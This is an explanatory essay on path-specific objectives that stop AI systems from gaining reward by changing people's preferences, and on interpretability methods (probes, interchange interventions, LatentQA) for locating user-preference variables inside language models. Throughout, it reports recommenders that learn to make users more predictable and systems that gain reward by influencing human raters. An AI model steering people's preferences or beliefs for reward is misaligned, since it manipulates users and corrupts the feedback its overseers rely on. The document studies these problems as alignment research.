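# Locating human preference and belief variables inside learned world models

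## What a path-specific objective needs to know about the human

A path-specific objective is a rule for training an AI system that gives credit for only some of the consequences of the system's actions. An ordinary training objective counts every consequence that raises the reward. For example, a news recommender rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what its readers like, or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. A path-specific objective rewards only the first. It computes the reward as though the readers' tastes had developed as they would have under some harmless default, so the designers need a variable that represents those tastes.

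Nobody builds a variable for the human's preferences or beliefs into large language models, or into agents that learn games or robot control through deep reinforcement learning (trial and reward, with a large neural network making the choices). These systems may have learned one in training anyway, because tracking what people want and believe helps in predicting and serving them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have started to look for one. What they would need to find depends on how the objective uses the variable.

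Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, treated the recommender problem as a gap between ends and means. The designers specify an end, accurate prediction of clicks, but leave the means open, so a system that changes its readers does not violate its objective. They point out that the problem can return wherever human feedback enters training, since a system can score better by altering people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. Fixing this through the reward would require ranking the preferences that people might come to hold, and few designers would trust themselves or each other to do that. The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and remove the system's incentive to interfere with people's preferences.

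### Drawing an incentive

To remove that reason, researchers first need to locate it, which they do with a causal influence diagram, a graph of a decision problem in which arrows stand for causal influence and never form a loop. Decision nodes represent what the AI system chooses, utility nodes represent what it is trying to maximise, and structure nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a decision node marks information available at the time of choosing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an app that recommends a calorie intake to improve its user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the person is, which the app cannot observe, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows run from physical activity to step count, from step count to the recommendation,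 and from both physical activity and the recommendation to fitness.

The graph gives only the structure. To calculate anything, we also need to give each node except the decision a function that sets its value from the nodes pointing to it and a source of randomness. A policy, which is a rule that turns the available information into a choice, supplies the decision's function. We can then answer what-if questions by setting a variable by hand, cutting the arrows into it, and working out what changes downstream.

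A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if it can influence that variable and the variable in turn influences its utility. The 2019 definition was broader and included any variable that the system would gain from setting at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would then have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to bring that about. They proposed the narrower notion, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) gave it its current name in *Agent Incentives*.

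The definition uses U(d, X(d′)), the utility when the system makes decision d but the variable X takes the value it would have had under a different decision d′. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a given situation if, under every optimal policy, some d′ makes the expected value of U(d, X(d′)) differ from that of U(d, X(d)), where d is the decision the policy makes. *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives a more intuitive version in which the system has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes any difference to utility.

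*Agent Incentives* illustrates the definition with a recommender that displays either a political or an apolitical post. The post affects the reader's opinion, and the post and opinion together determine the clicks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the apolitical post leaves the reader calm, and a calm reader clicks on it with probability 0.5. The political post agitates the reader, and an agitated reader clicks on it with probability 0.8, whereas a calm reader would click on it with probability 0.4. The best policy for clicks is to show the political post, which yields 0.8 expected clicks. If the reader saw the political post but held the opinion that the apolitical post would have produced, expected clicks would drop to 0.4. Because the two figures differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the reader's opinion.

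A causal diagram can show whether such an incentive is possible even if the functions relating its variables are unknown. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision can't affect X, and if no path leads from X to utility, changing X can't affect utility. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, some set of functions produces the incentive. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the functions are, but finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it relies on the arrows being drawn correctly.

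The instrumental control incentive criterion also excludes side effects. A system has no such incentive over a variable that doesn't affect its utility, even if an optimal policy changes that variable every time.

Human feedback fails the test much as clicks do. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, note that a person has to observe a system's behaviour before rating it, so the behaviour can influence the person, whose state determines the rating. This creates a directed path from decision through human preferences to reward, even when the interaction lasts only one step. Giving the rater an AI assistant that points out errors and warns of manipulation may make manipulation harder, but it doesn't remove the path.

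### Scoring with a substituted value

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) distinguish parts of the world that are easy to write a reward for, such as the bandwidth that a recommender's videos consume, from parts they call delicate. A delicate part is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that a system deliberately steering it could easily do harm.

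A person's preferences are subtle for at least two of the reasons the paper lists. There may be no defensible ranking of them, and even if there were one, we might not trust the designers to write it down. Things other than preferences can also be delicate. The market price of an asset is delicate if the law forbids steering it. The physical machinery that computes the reward is delicate too, because a system that tampered with it might no longer receive any penalty for doing so.

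A delicate part of the world is a candidate for protection. For the protection to work, Farquhar and his co-authors also require that part to be stable, meaning that influence not aimed at any goal is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

A path-specific objective divides the world into a delicate part, Z, and the rest, S. It scores an action a by the reward a would earn if Z took the values it would have had under a chosen default action ā. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into Z from the system's actions and from S, from the moment of decision onwards, but keeps the arrows out of Z. The reward still depends on what people want, so a recommender can raise its score by catering to their tastes but not by changing them. With the invented numbers above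 and the apolitical post as the default, the political post now scores 0.4 and the apolitical post 0.5, so the recommender shows the apolitical one.

A path-specific objective differs from an impact measure, which penalises the system for how far a person's preferences depart from what they would have been without it. The penalty gives the system a reason to hold preferences at that baseline, and Ward and colleagues observe that the system might try to prevent a user from developing new interests. They write that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence". Krueger and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in a footnote. They preferred a system with no incentive either to change people's preferences or to preserve them, because preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments or evidence.

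Everything now depends on the substituted value. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose it.

The most principled option is a policy baseline, in which the designers pick a trustworthy policy and simulate how Z would develop under it. This requires a simulation of the whole system good enough to follow the person through events that never happened. A state baseline needs only a rule, written by the designers, for how Z tends to change by itself given its previous value and the rest of the state, with no hypothetical policy. The crudest option is a fixed state, in which the designers record Z at the time of the decision and score the action as if Z stayed there. This is reasonable when they expect Z to change little.

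All three obey one restriction: the substituted value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation. If it did, the path would be open again. Consider a chatbot whose designers estimate a user's preferences from the user's reply to a message and then use that estimate to score the same message. The message can shape the reply, so the chatbot would regain exactly the incentive that the designers meant to remove. They would have to take the estimate from before the message or from a simulation that the message cannot touch. (Over more than one time step, experiments alone generally cannot measure these path-specific effects, which is another reason the calculation happens in simulation.)

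### Ice cream and a river

The smallest of the paper's two demonstrations has an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. There is a long path and a short one, and a person is standing on the short one, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state. The agent has three actions, with these payoffs:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
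| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | person stays in the river, reward 0 |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. In a case this simple, the designers could penalise barging. A penalty of 11 would reduce that total to −1, and the agent would score higher by taking the long path. Farquhar and colleagues use the score with this penalty as an "oracle", a measure of good behaviour that designers would not have in the cases they care about.

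The path-specific agent never receives the penalty. It uses the fixed-state baseline, so while the person stands on the path, training scores every plan as though the person will stay there. Under this scoring, the short path earns no reward and barging wastes a move. The agent therefore takes the long path for a reward of 1, which is also the best available result on the oracle score.

The baseline refreshes at each decision, which affects how the agent behaves after an accident. Suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, and a random action knocks the person into the river. At the next decision the recorded position is "river", the short path is now worth 10, and the agent takes it. Its expected ordinary return rises from 1 to 1.43, and its oracle score falls from 1 to 0.9 because the accidental shoves are penalized. The paper describes this responsiveness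 as desirable in many cases. An agent that refused the short path even after an accident would do worse on the oracle score.

The objective may seem a bit cold, since it requires little of the agent and gives no credit for pulling the person out. With no discount for delay, a shove followed by the long path also adds up to 1 in the scored world, so the agent has no reason either to barge or to avoid barging. Any small penalty for delay would break the tie. But removing an incentive is different from prohibiting an act, and Krueger and colleagues remark that behaviour without an incentive behind it may still occur incidentally. Whether incidental behaviour does harm is the question of stability, and the result of the second demonstration is unfavourable.

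### A recommender with its users' preferences written down

That demonstration reuses a simulated news recommender from the 2020 paper by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has several types of user and article. A table W records how likely each type of user is to click on each type of article, and a list g records each user type's loyalty, meaning how often users of that type show up. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks or doesn't. Loyalty then rises or falls according to how much the user liked the top article, while interest in its topic always rises. Krueger and colleagues based the rule about interest on evidence that mere exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate. They say explicitly that they built preference drift into the simulation, and they asked whether the choice of learning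 algorithm makes it worse.

A recommender that learns only from its latest prediction gets no benefit from making its users more predictable in the future. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many recommenders side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A recommender whose earlier choices have made its users easier to predict scores higher and gets copied, so this selection rewards long-run effects that no single learning step captures. With selection, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. At matched levels of accuracy, the extra drift appeared only above 60 per cent, so only fairly strong recommenders exploited this incentive.

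Farquhar and colleagues ran a version with 10 user types and 10 article types, so W was a table of 100 numbers. They treated W as delicate but not loyalty, on the view that a service may try to earn loyalty by being good but should not try to influence its users' preferences. Each run lasted 2,000 steps with a round of selection every 10, and they averaged results over 100 random seeds. To make the objective path-specific, the training process recomputed each recommender's score with a substitute for the current W before selecting which recommenders to copy. The fixed-state baseline used the starting table. The policy baseline used the table that a recommender choosing articles at random would have produced. The state baseline used a table in which each user type's preference for its favourite topic grew slightly at each step.

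All three slowed the drift, measured as the cosine distance between the starting and current W (roughly, how far the pattern of interests has turned from where it began). The policy baseline did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and the extra computation added less than 15 per cent to training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which rotates recommenders among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence, fared worse. It reduced drift early on but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and by the end preferences had moved more.

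None of the methods stopped the drift. Users in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see, so even a recommender choosing at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics repeatedly. The experiment therefore separates two sources of preference change: selection for recommenders that benefit from changing their users, and accurate prediction when exposure increases interest. The path-specific objective removes the incentive behind the first but does not address the second. Ward and colleagues concede that path-specific objectives do not help with echo chambers and filter bubbles in real systems either.

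How much this matters outside a simulation depends on whether real people are more like the puzzle box or more like the rows and columns of W. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already live among influences pulling in many directions and can think for themselves. They also give a case against this, building on work by Armstrong and Gorman. The content a user finds most interesting might happen to be the content that would radicalise them, in which case a system with no incentive to change the user's beliefs would still change them. Showing that a system is stable is much harder than finding one clear example of instability, and they offer no method for doing so. I would put more weight on the incentive result than on any hope of stability, but both come from a toy world whose rules its designers chose.

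### Nothing in a language model bears the label W

In both demonstrations, the designers could read the current value of the delicate state W before each decision, run it forward under a policy that nobody had followed, and overwrite it and recompute the reward. This was trivial because they had written W and the rule by which it changes into the program themselves. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulties that arise without this access. Designers have to decide how to divide the real world into the nodes of a graph, and they have to observe the delicate state at least in part. The paper singles out psychological states such as beliefs as hard to observe. Ward and colleagues likewise say that the method requires a causal model that includes the user's preferences. They cite work by Carroll and colleagues that infers such a model from recorded interactions between a user and a recommender,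 and they leave the step from that toy environment to real systems to future research.

What the human wants is much harder to locate in a language model. The model takes in text and produces probabilities for the next piece of text. To do this, it computes activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. There are a great many activations, and none is labeled as representing what the user wants.

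Researchers often use two basic techniques, probing and steering, to search learned world models. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations, such as whether the person typing believes a certain claim. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network uses it. Steering means adding a vector (one number for each activation at some point in the network) to the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Researchers use the term user model for whatever a network represents about the person it is talking to. This can include the person's age or education, a preference variable for what the person wants, and a belief variable for what the person takes to be true.

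Preferences and beliefs need to be kept apart, because a path-specific objective treats everything it protects in the same way. Suppose the designers of an assistant mean to protect the user's preferences but protect the user's beliefs by mistake. The assistant then gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing what the user believes, so an answer that clears up a misunderstanding would score as though the user still misunderstood.

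In the simulation, W was the users' full preferences and the designers read it directly, so the simulation also could not show the gap between a person's preferences and a model's estimate of them. A preference variable inside a language model would be such an estimate, formed from a few paragraphs of text, and it can be wrong or out of date. Interpretability can at best recover that estimate, but the objective requires the person's actual preferences.

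## What counts as finding a variable inside a network

A large network computes so many activations that some combination of them will track almost any fact about the person typing, whether or not the network has any use for it. Designers who want to protect a person's preferences therefore need more than a correlation. They need a located variable, meaning a part of the activations that carries what the person wants or believes, together with a method for reading it. Before an objective could rely on such a variable, it would have to pass five tests:

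1. Researchers can read it more accurately than the wording of the input alone would allow.
2. The network uses it, as an intervention shows.
3. Editing it leaves other variables alone.
4. It is complete: all influence through the person's preferences passes through it.
5. The network also represents how actions would change it.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for saying that a network has learned and uses a model of the world, covering readability, use and completeness. One of its examples concerns a person's state of mind. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that the value of a single neuron predicted the reviewer's sentiment. In this example, the world is the reviewer, the input is the review text, and the neuron is a model of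 one feature of the world. Li and colleagues require the function that reads the model off the activations to be simple, such as a linear formula or the value of one neuron, because a complicated enough function could do the modelling by itself.

### Reading more than the wording

A probe can score well because it has learned the task on its own, which reveals little about what the network computes. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe to predict random labels for the inputs. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, a definition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still uses. If a probe reached 90 per cent accuracy on users' real preferences and 85 per cent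 on random ones, its score on the real preferences would mostly reflect its capacity to memorise.

A selective probe may still be reading something obvious in the text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information to it. A network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more information about the user than the text does. The network can only make that information easier to extract. Li and colleagues therefore count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same information directly from the input.

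Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned this idea into a scale. It uses R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for. The floor is the best R² that a declared set of simple inputs allows, such as counts of words. The ceiling is the best R² that the full input allows, and the gap between the two is the headroom. A probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

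U = (R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the method on small networks that combine the results of several scientific studies, where he could compute the floor and ceiling exactly. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. On data like the training data, a probe for the studies' total precision reached an R² of 0.64, against a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so U was 0.78. On noisier data the probe's R² fell to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell to 0.47 and the floor rose to 0.09, so U was 0.82. R² fell because the data were less informative, not because the representation had degraded, since the network still recovered about the same share of the available information.

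Headroom can disappear because the floor is too high or because the ceiling is too low. The floor reaches the ceiling when a user writes "I want to lose weight", since the wording already states the preference and a probe can't demonstrate anything beyond it. The ceiling is too low when a user asks only for the capital of Peru, which reveals almost nothing about what else they want.

Garg also applied the method to the best-known evidence for user models. Chen and colleagues (2024) had trained linear probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B, using conversations in which language models played the users. Garg took the released conversations, between 2,900 and 4,500 for each attribute, and trained an ordinary text classifier on short sequences of words and letters. He used accuracy instead of R² and set the ceiling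 to 1.

| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone | Reading probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The reading probes scored 0.94–0.98, all within the 95 per cent interval of the wording-only classifier. A classifier given only the user's side of the conversation did about as well, at 0.91–0.98, so the clues are in what the simulated users wrote. Chen and colleagues used separate probes to steer the model, and all of these scored below the wording-only classifier. The values of U are less precise than they look, because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08 and a difference of one or two points in accuracy changes U a lot. Garg prefers to compare the raw scores.

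Garg concludes that the published scores cannot establish whether the model has a user model. The role-played conversations were meant to reveal each attribute, so a model with a rich picture of its user would score the same as one without. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style rather than information about the user.

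Other probes pass this test. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. For statements comparing the sizes of numbers, wording alone almost always gives the answer. But when Garg trained a wording-only classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, no better than chance. The published probes scored 0.97 when trained and tested on the same two sets of statements. Researchers could run a similar experiment for preferences by training a probe on users who say what they want and testing it on users who show it in some other way.

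The result depends on what goes into the floor. For a network trained on the board game Othello, one of Garg's probes recovered 72 per cent of the headroom above the crudest description of the moves, but only 45 per cent above a description that recorded who had placed each disc. He recommends fixing the floor before looking at any probe scores. U can also understate what a network adds, because the activations may have lost some of the wording that the floor includes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced conditional probing, which avoids this by training one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the activations together.

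An objective based on a variable that tracks only people's wording would fail when they don't say what they want, as when a user says that any restaurant is fine but doesn't mean it. And if a text classifier can infer preferences just as well, designers could use it instead of looking inside the network.

### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical network whose activations fall into two halves. One half contains an accurate model of the world, but the later layers read only the other half. A probe would find the model even though the network's behavior would not depend on it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a condition from Harding (2023) that excludes such cases. Under this condition, a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information to perform its task.

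Whether the network uses a variable matters to designers because an unused variable can become inaccurate without raising the training loss. The network may also track the user through another variable that nobody has found, in which case protecting the unused one would achieve nothing.

One way to test whether a network uses a variable is to remove that variable. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier could beat guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. The table shows percentages for when BERT could see the word it was predicting.

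| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation, across the properties they tested, between how well a probe could read a property from BERT and how much removing it reduced BERT's accuracy. A probe could find the starts of phrases 85 per cent of the time, yet removing that information did not reduce accuracy. Removing part of speech reduced accuracy three times as much as removing named entities (labels for people, places and so on), though the probes read both about equally well.

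The last column is a control, because any large deletion does damage. Removing the grammatical dependencies took out 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so the size of the deletion explains most of that drop. As another control, the researchers supplied the true label again and retrained the final step. Accuracy returned to 97 per cent for part of speech but only 74 per cent for dependencies, so deleting the dependencies had removed other information too.

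*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) formally defines interchange interventions, which allow a more specific prediction. Researchers run the network on a base input and on a source input, then run the base input again while overwriting one part of the network's state with its value from the source run. Suppose two users ask about the same job offer, one because she wants more money and the other because she wants more free time. If researchers copy a genuine preference variable from the second conversation into the first, the advice should shift towards free time while still answering the first user's question. The usual score is the fraction of such pairs on which the network behaves as predicted. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the hypothesis for the pairs tested but doesn't prove that the network works that way in general.

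### How a swap can mislead

Researchers rarely know in advance which directions carry a variable, so they often use a search to find them. The standard method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a transformation of the activations until swapping parts of the result between inputs produces the predicted behaviour. Success is weaker evidence when the search allows more flexible transformations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, the search achieved a perfect score even on untrained language models, for a task of completing sentences with the right name. Restricting the search to linear transformations avoids this result, but it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly.

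Even a linear search can overstate a variable's effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that swapping a learned part of a network's state often changes the output more than swapping the whole state. In one small model reading movie reviews, swapping a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping everything. They showed that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. Search methods that reward larger effects select such parts, and most of the excess went away when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the search to aim for the network's actual effect. Swapping the whole state involves no learning, so researchers can use it as a reference to check a learned direction.

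The swapped direction may also work by waking up a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a toy network in which one neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while another could affect the output but never varies. A direction that combines the two looks like the real variable, because a swap carries the variation from the first neuron into the second. One way to detect this is to remove the disconnected component from the direction and repeat the swap. If the effect survives, the illusion is less likely. (Others have disputed Makelov and colleagues' interpretation of one real case.)

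The general problem is that swaps put networks into states they would never reach by themselves. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a disc of normal states. Combining the horizontal position of a point on the right edge with the vertical position of a point on the top edge gives a point outside the disc. They found such departures with three common intervention methods. Some are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate hidden pathways that happen to produce the expected answer, or that change behaviour only in contexts the researchers didn't test.

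A direction that works through a dormant pathway may be good enough for an experimenter who only wants to steer a model. A path-specific objective can't use it, because in ordinary conversations the person's preferences would still affect the model's behaviour through their usual pathway, and the designers would have protected something else.

### Precise enough and complete enough

An edit to a preference variable should change only the model's estimate of what the person wants. *RAVEL* (Huang et al., 2024) tests the same requirement on facts stored in language models. For example, researchers try to replace a city's country with that of another city without changing its continent or language. One score measures whether the country changes, another measures whether the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is a weighted average of the two. In similar tests in *MIB* (Mueller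 et al., 2025), swapping the entire vector failed to separate the attributes, while distributed alignment search found meaningful signal in the middle layers. Huang et al. warn that a model may store two attributes in a way that no edit can fully separate.

A person's preferences and beliefs are the pair of variables most likely to cause trouble if a network combines them. Suppose a user wants to give up bread because she thinks it causes her headaches. If one variable represents both the preference and the belief, designers can't protect the preference without also protecting the belief.

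Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if its value determines everything the network outputs, and they doubt that anyone will find one in a system like ChatGPT. A path-specific objective has a weaker requirement, because information about grammar can bypass the preference variable as long as no influence of the person's preferences does.

That is still demanding in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because it keeps a separate state for each piece of text at each layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying every state in one layer has the same effect as replacing the whole input. Copying the state at a single position usually has a different effect, because later layers still use the states at the other positions. In one of their examples, two reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and copying either word's state at an early layer moves the answer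 about half as far as copying the whole layer. A user's preferences may affect every sentence of a conversation, so the relevant information may be spread across many positions. Li and colleagues add that a network may read and write a variable at several layers, so an edit at one layer may not be enough.

Swapping a whole layer captures the preference completely, but it also swaps the question, the language and everything the user believes. Swapping a single direction may isolate the preference but miss most of the places where the network stores it. Researchers need something between these extremes, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it exists in any particular model.

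Leaks matter because one open path is enough to create an instrumental control incentive, and a strong optimiser may exploit even a narrow one. Some leaks would not show up in any experiment on the network. For example, a video service's model might represent a viewer's taste in films but not her weakening resolve to go to bed. Swaps could show that the taste variable is complete within the network, but the service would still gain by wearing down her resolve.

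### What an action would do to the variable

Most interpretability work looks for the current value of a variable. Li and colleagues limit their definition to this and leave the effects of actions to future work. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also requires a world model's internal state to change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and to reflect the consequences of an agent's actions.

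The information an objective requires depends on its baseline value. A fixed-state baseline requires only the current value, and a state baseline also requires a rule for how preferences change on their own. A policy baseline requires a model of how actions change people. The designers could build that model from data on real users, but they can take it from the network only if the network contains it.

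Accurate forecasts wouldn't show whether a network represents the effects of its recommendations. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes a predictor, which predicts what is likely to happen next, from a causal model, which estimates what would happen under an intervention. A recommender that shows political posts to people who were already becoming more political might correctly forecast that they will continue to do so, even if the posts have no effect. To test for a causal model, researchers could vary the recommendation at random, follow the readers, and check whether the network's activations before the recommendation predict the different outcomes.

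A network that passes this test can predict how each possible message would change someone's preferences, so it has the information it would need to manipulate them. A path-specific objective removes the reward for using the information that way, but leaves the information in the network.

### The person, the estimate and the activation

A variable could pass all five tests and still misrepresent the person's preference. Suppose Ana, who wants to stay in on Friday evenings, asks an assistant to plan them. The assistant infers from her cheerful messages that she wants company, and some pattern of activations encodes this inference. Ana's preference, the assistant's estimate of it and the activation that encodes the estimate are three separate things. A researcher who overwrites the activation changes the assistant's estimate for that conversation, but not Ana's preference. The assistant might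 also change Ana's mind by describing a party, but not update its estimate until she replies.

Probing tends to blur the distinction because researchers need labels and seldom know what people really want. With the sentiment neuron, the labels came from people who judged the reviews, so the neuron matched a reader's judgement of the writer, which may differ from what the writer felt. A model's mistakes can help show what it represents. Harding holds that a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, although *Representation in large language models* disputes that this condition is necessary. If the assistant mistakenly books a noisy restaurant for Ana exactly when the activation indicates that she wants company, the error is evidence that the activation carries an estimate of her wishes.

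A path-specific objective removes the causal path that runs through the person's actual preferences, because the designers simulate those preferences using an estimate. The system can still respond to the actual preferences, as the ice-cream agent did when it found the person already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues show that an earlier proposal amounts to a fixed-state baseline. In that proposal, designers learn a model of someone's preferences, freeze it and use it to compute the reward. A preference variable located inside a network could supply such a frozen model. Designers would read the estimate before the system acts and use it to compute the reward, without editing the network.

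Deleting the activation during the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, is a different operation. It would make the assistant plan Ana's evening without regard to what she wants. The assistant could also still have an incentive to change her, because the deletion doesn't change the reward. In the earlier example of political and apolitical posts, even a recommender with no information about its readers would learn from clicks to show everyone the political post, unless the designers changed how they scored the recommender.

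## Reading and editing a language model's picture of its user

Researchers looking for user models began with demographics, because a person's age or gender is easier to label than what the person wants. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard beside the chat window that shows the model's current estimates of the user and lets the user change them. TalkTuner is built on the demographic probes that Garg later re-examined.

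In a trial with 19 people, the estimates were right 78 per cent of the time after six turns of conversation, well below the probes' scores on role-played conversations. Real users reveal themselves less readily than role-played ones, so accuracy in practice is probably closer to 78 per cent.

These estimates can change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports on probes that read a small model's estimate of the user's age group. When a new user took over a conversation, the model, Llama-3.2 3B, typically adjusted its estimate to the new user in about one turn, or immediately if it was told about the switch. If preference estimates change as fast, they could give a designer a current reading of someone's preferences, but a single reply from the assistant may be enough to influence them. This is one more reason to take the reading before the assistant's message.

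Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, described the same behaviour with a causal model in which cues in the prompt affect what the language model infers about the user's background, and that inference affects the response. They treated the inference as a variable that nobody can set directly and proposed an indirect way to estimate its effect. Interpretability researchers try to set it directly by editing activations, which requires knowing where to edit and what those activations represent.

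### Labels from the model's own assumptions

A probe trained on users' actual ages learns to predict those ages, but the model's behaviour depends on its own guess, which may be wrong. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore took their labels from the model's behaviour. To find out what nationality a model had assumed, they continued the conversation with a question whose answer depends on nationality, such as where to renew a driving licence. A second language model then judged which nationality the answer implied.

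Choi and her co-authors at the AI research lab Transluce call the result a revealed belief. The term refers to the model's estimate of the user, not to a belief variable.

The same procedure could reveal an assumed preference. If a user asks an assistant to plan a Friday evening, the plan shows whether the assistant has assumed that the user wants company. It is hard to find a follow-up question that doesn't suggest its own answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever was asking. For real conversations they found only two requests that worked, a Wikipedia-style biography box and an obituary, and those worked only for gender and only in the smaller of their two models. Questions about preferences may suggest their own answers even more strongly, since most requests for a plan have a conventional answer.

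For training, they built a synthetic dataset, SynthSys, that covers 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each. Each example pairs a hidden instruction that reveals something about the user, such as how often they exercise, with a question whose answer should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat. They kept a pair only if the model's answer reflected the right value, and did so more strongly than without the instruction. The second condition matters because models assume some things by default, such as that a user lives in the United States. This filtering left about 79,000 examples for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 and about 110,000 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

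### Asking questions about activations

A linear probe is trained to predict one fixed variable. LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a second language model to answer questions in ordinary English about the first model's activations. Choi and colleagues trained a copy of the model under study as this decoder. They replaced a stretch of dummy text in its input with activations, added a question such as which nationality the model attributes to the user, and trained it to give the right answer. They took the activations only from the user's question, so the decoder couldn't simply read the instruction that revealed the attribute.

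The researchers tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with survey data about the participants. For the smaller Llama model, the decoder's answers matched the participants' gender 61 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder's answers matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73 per cent of the time, more often than those of a linear probe trained on the participants' real gender. This comparison is a little unfair to the probe, which read only five positions in the text while the decoder read the user's whole last message. A decoder for preferences would probably also recover what the model assumes about users more accurately than what is true of them.

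With the larger Llama model, the decoder got 47 per cent of participants' genders right, which is no better than guessing at random between male and female. Asking the model directly, in two different ways, got 26 and 6 per cent right. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve.

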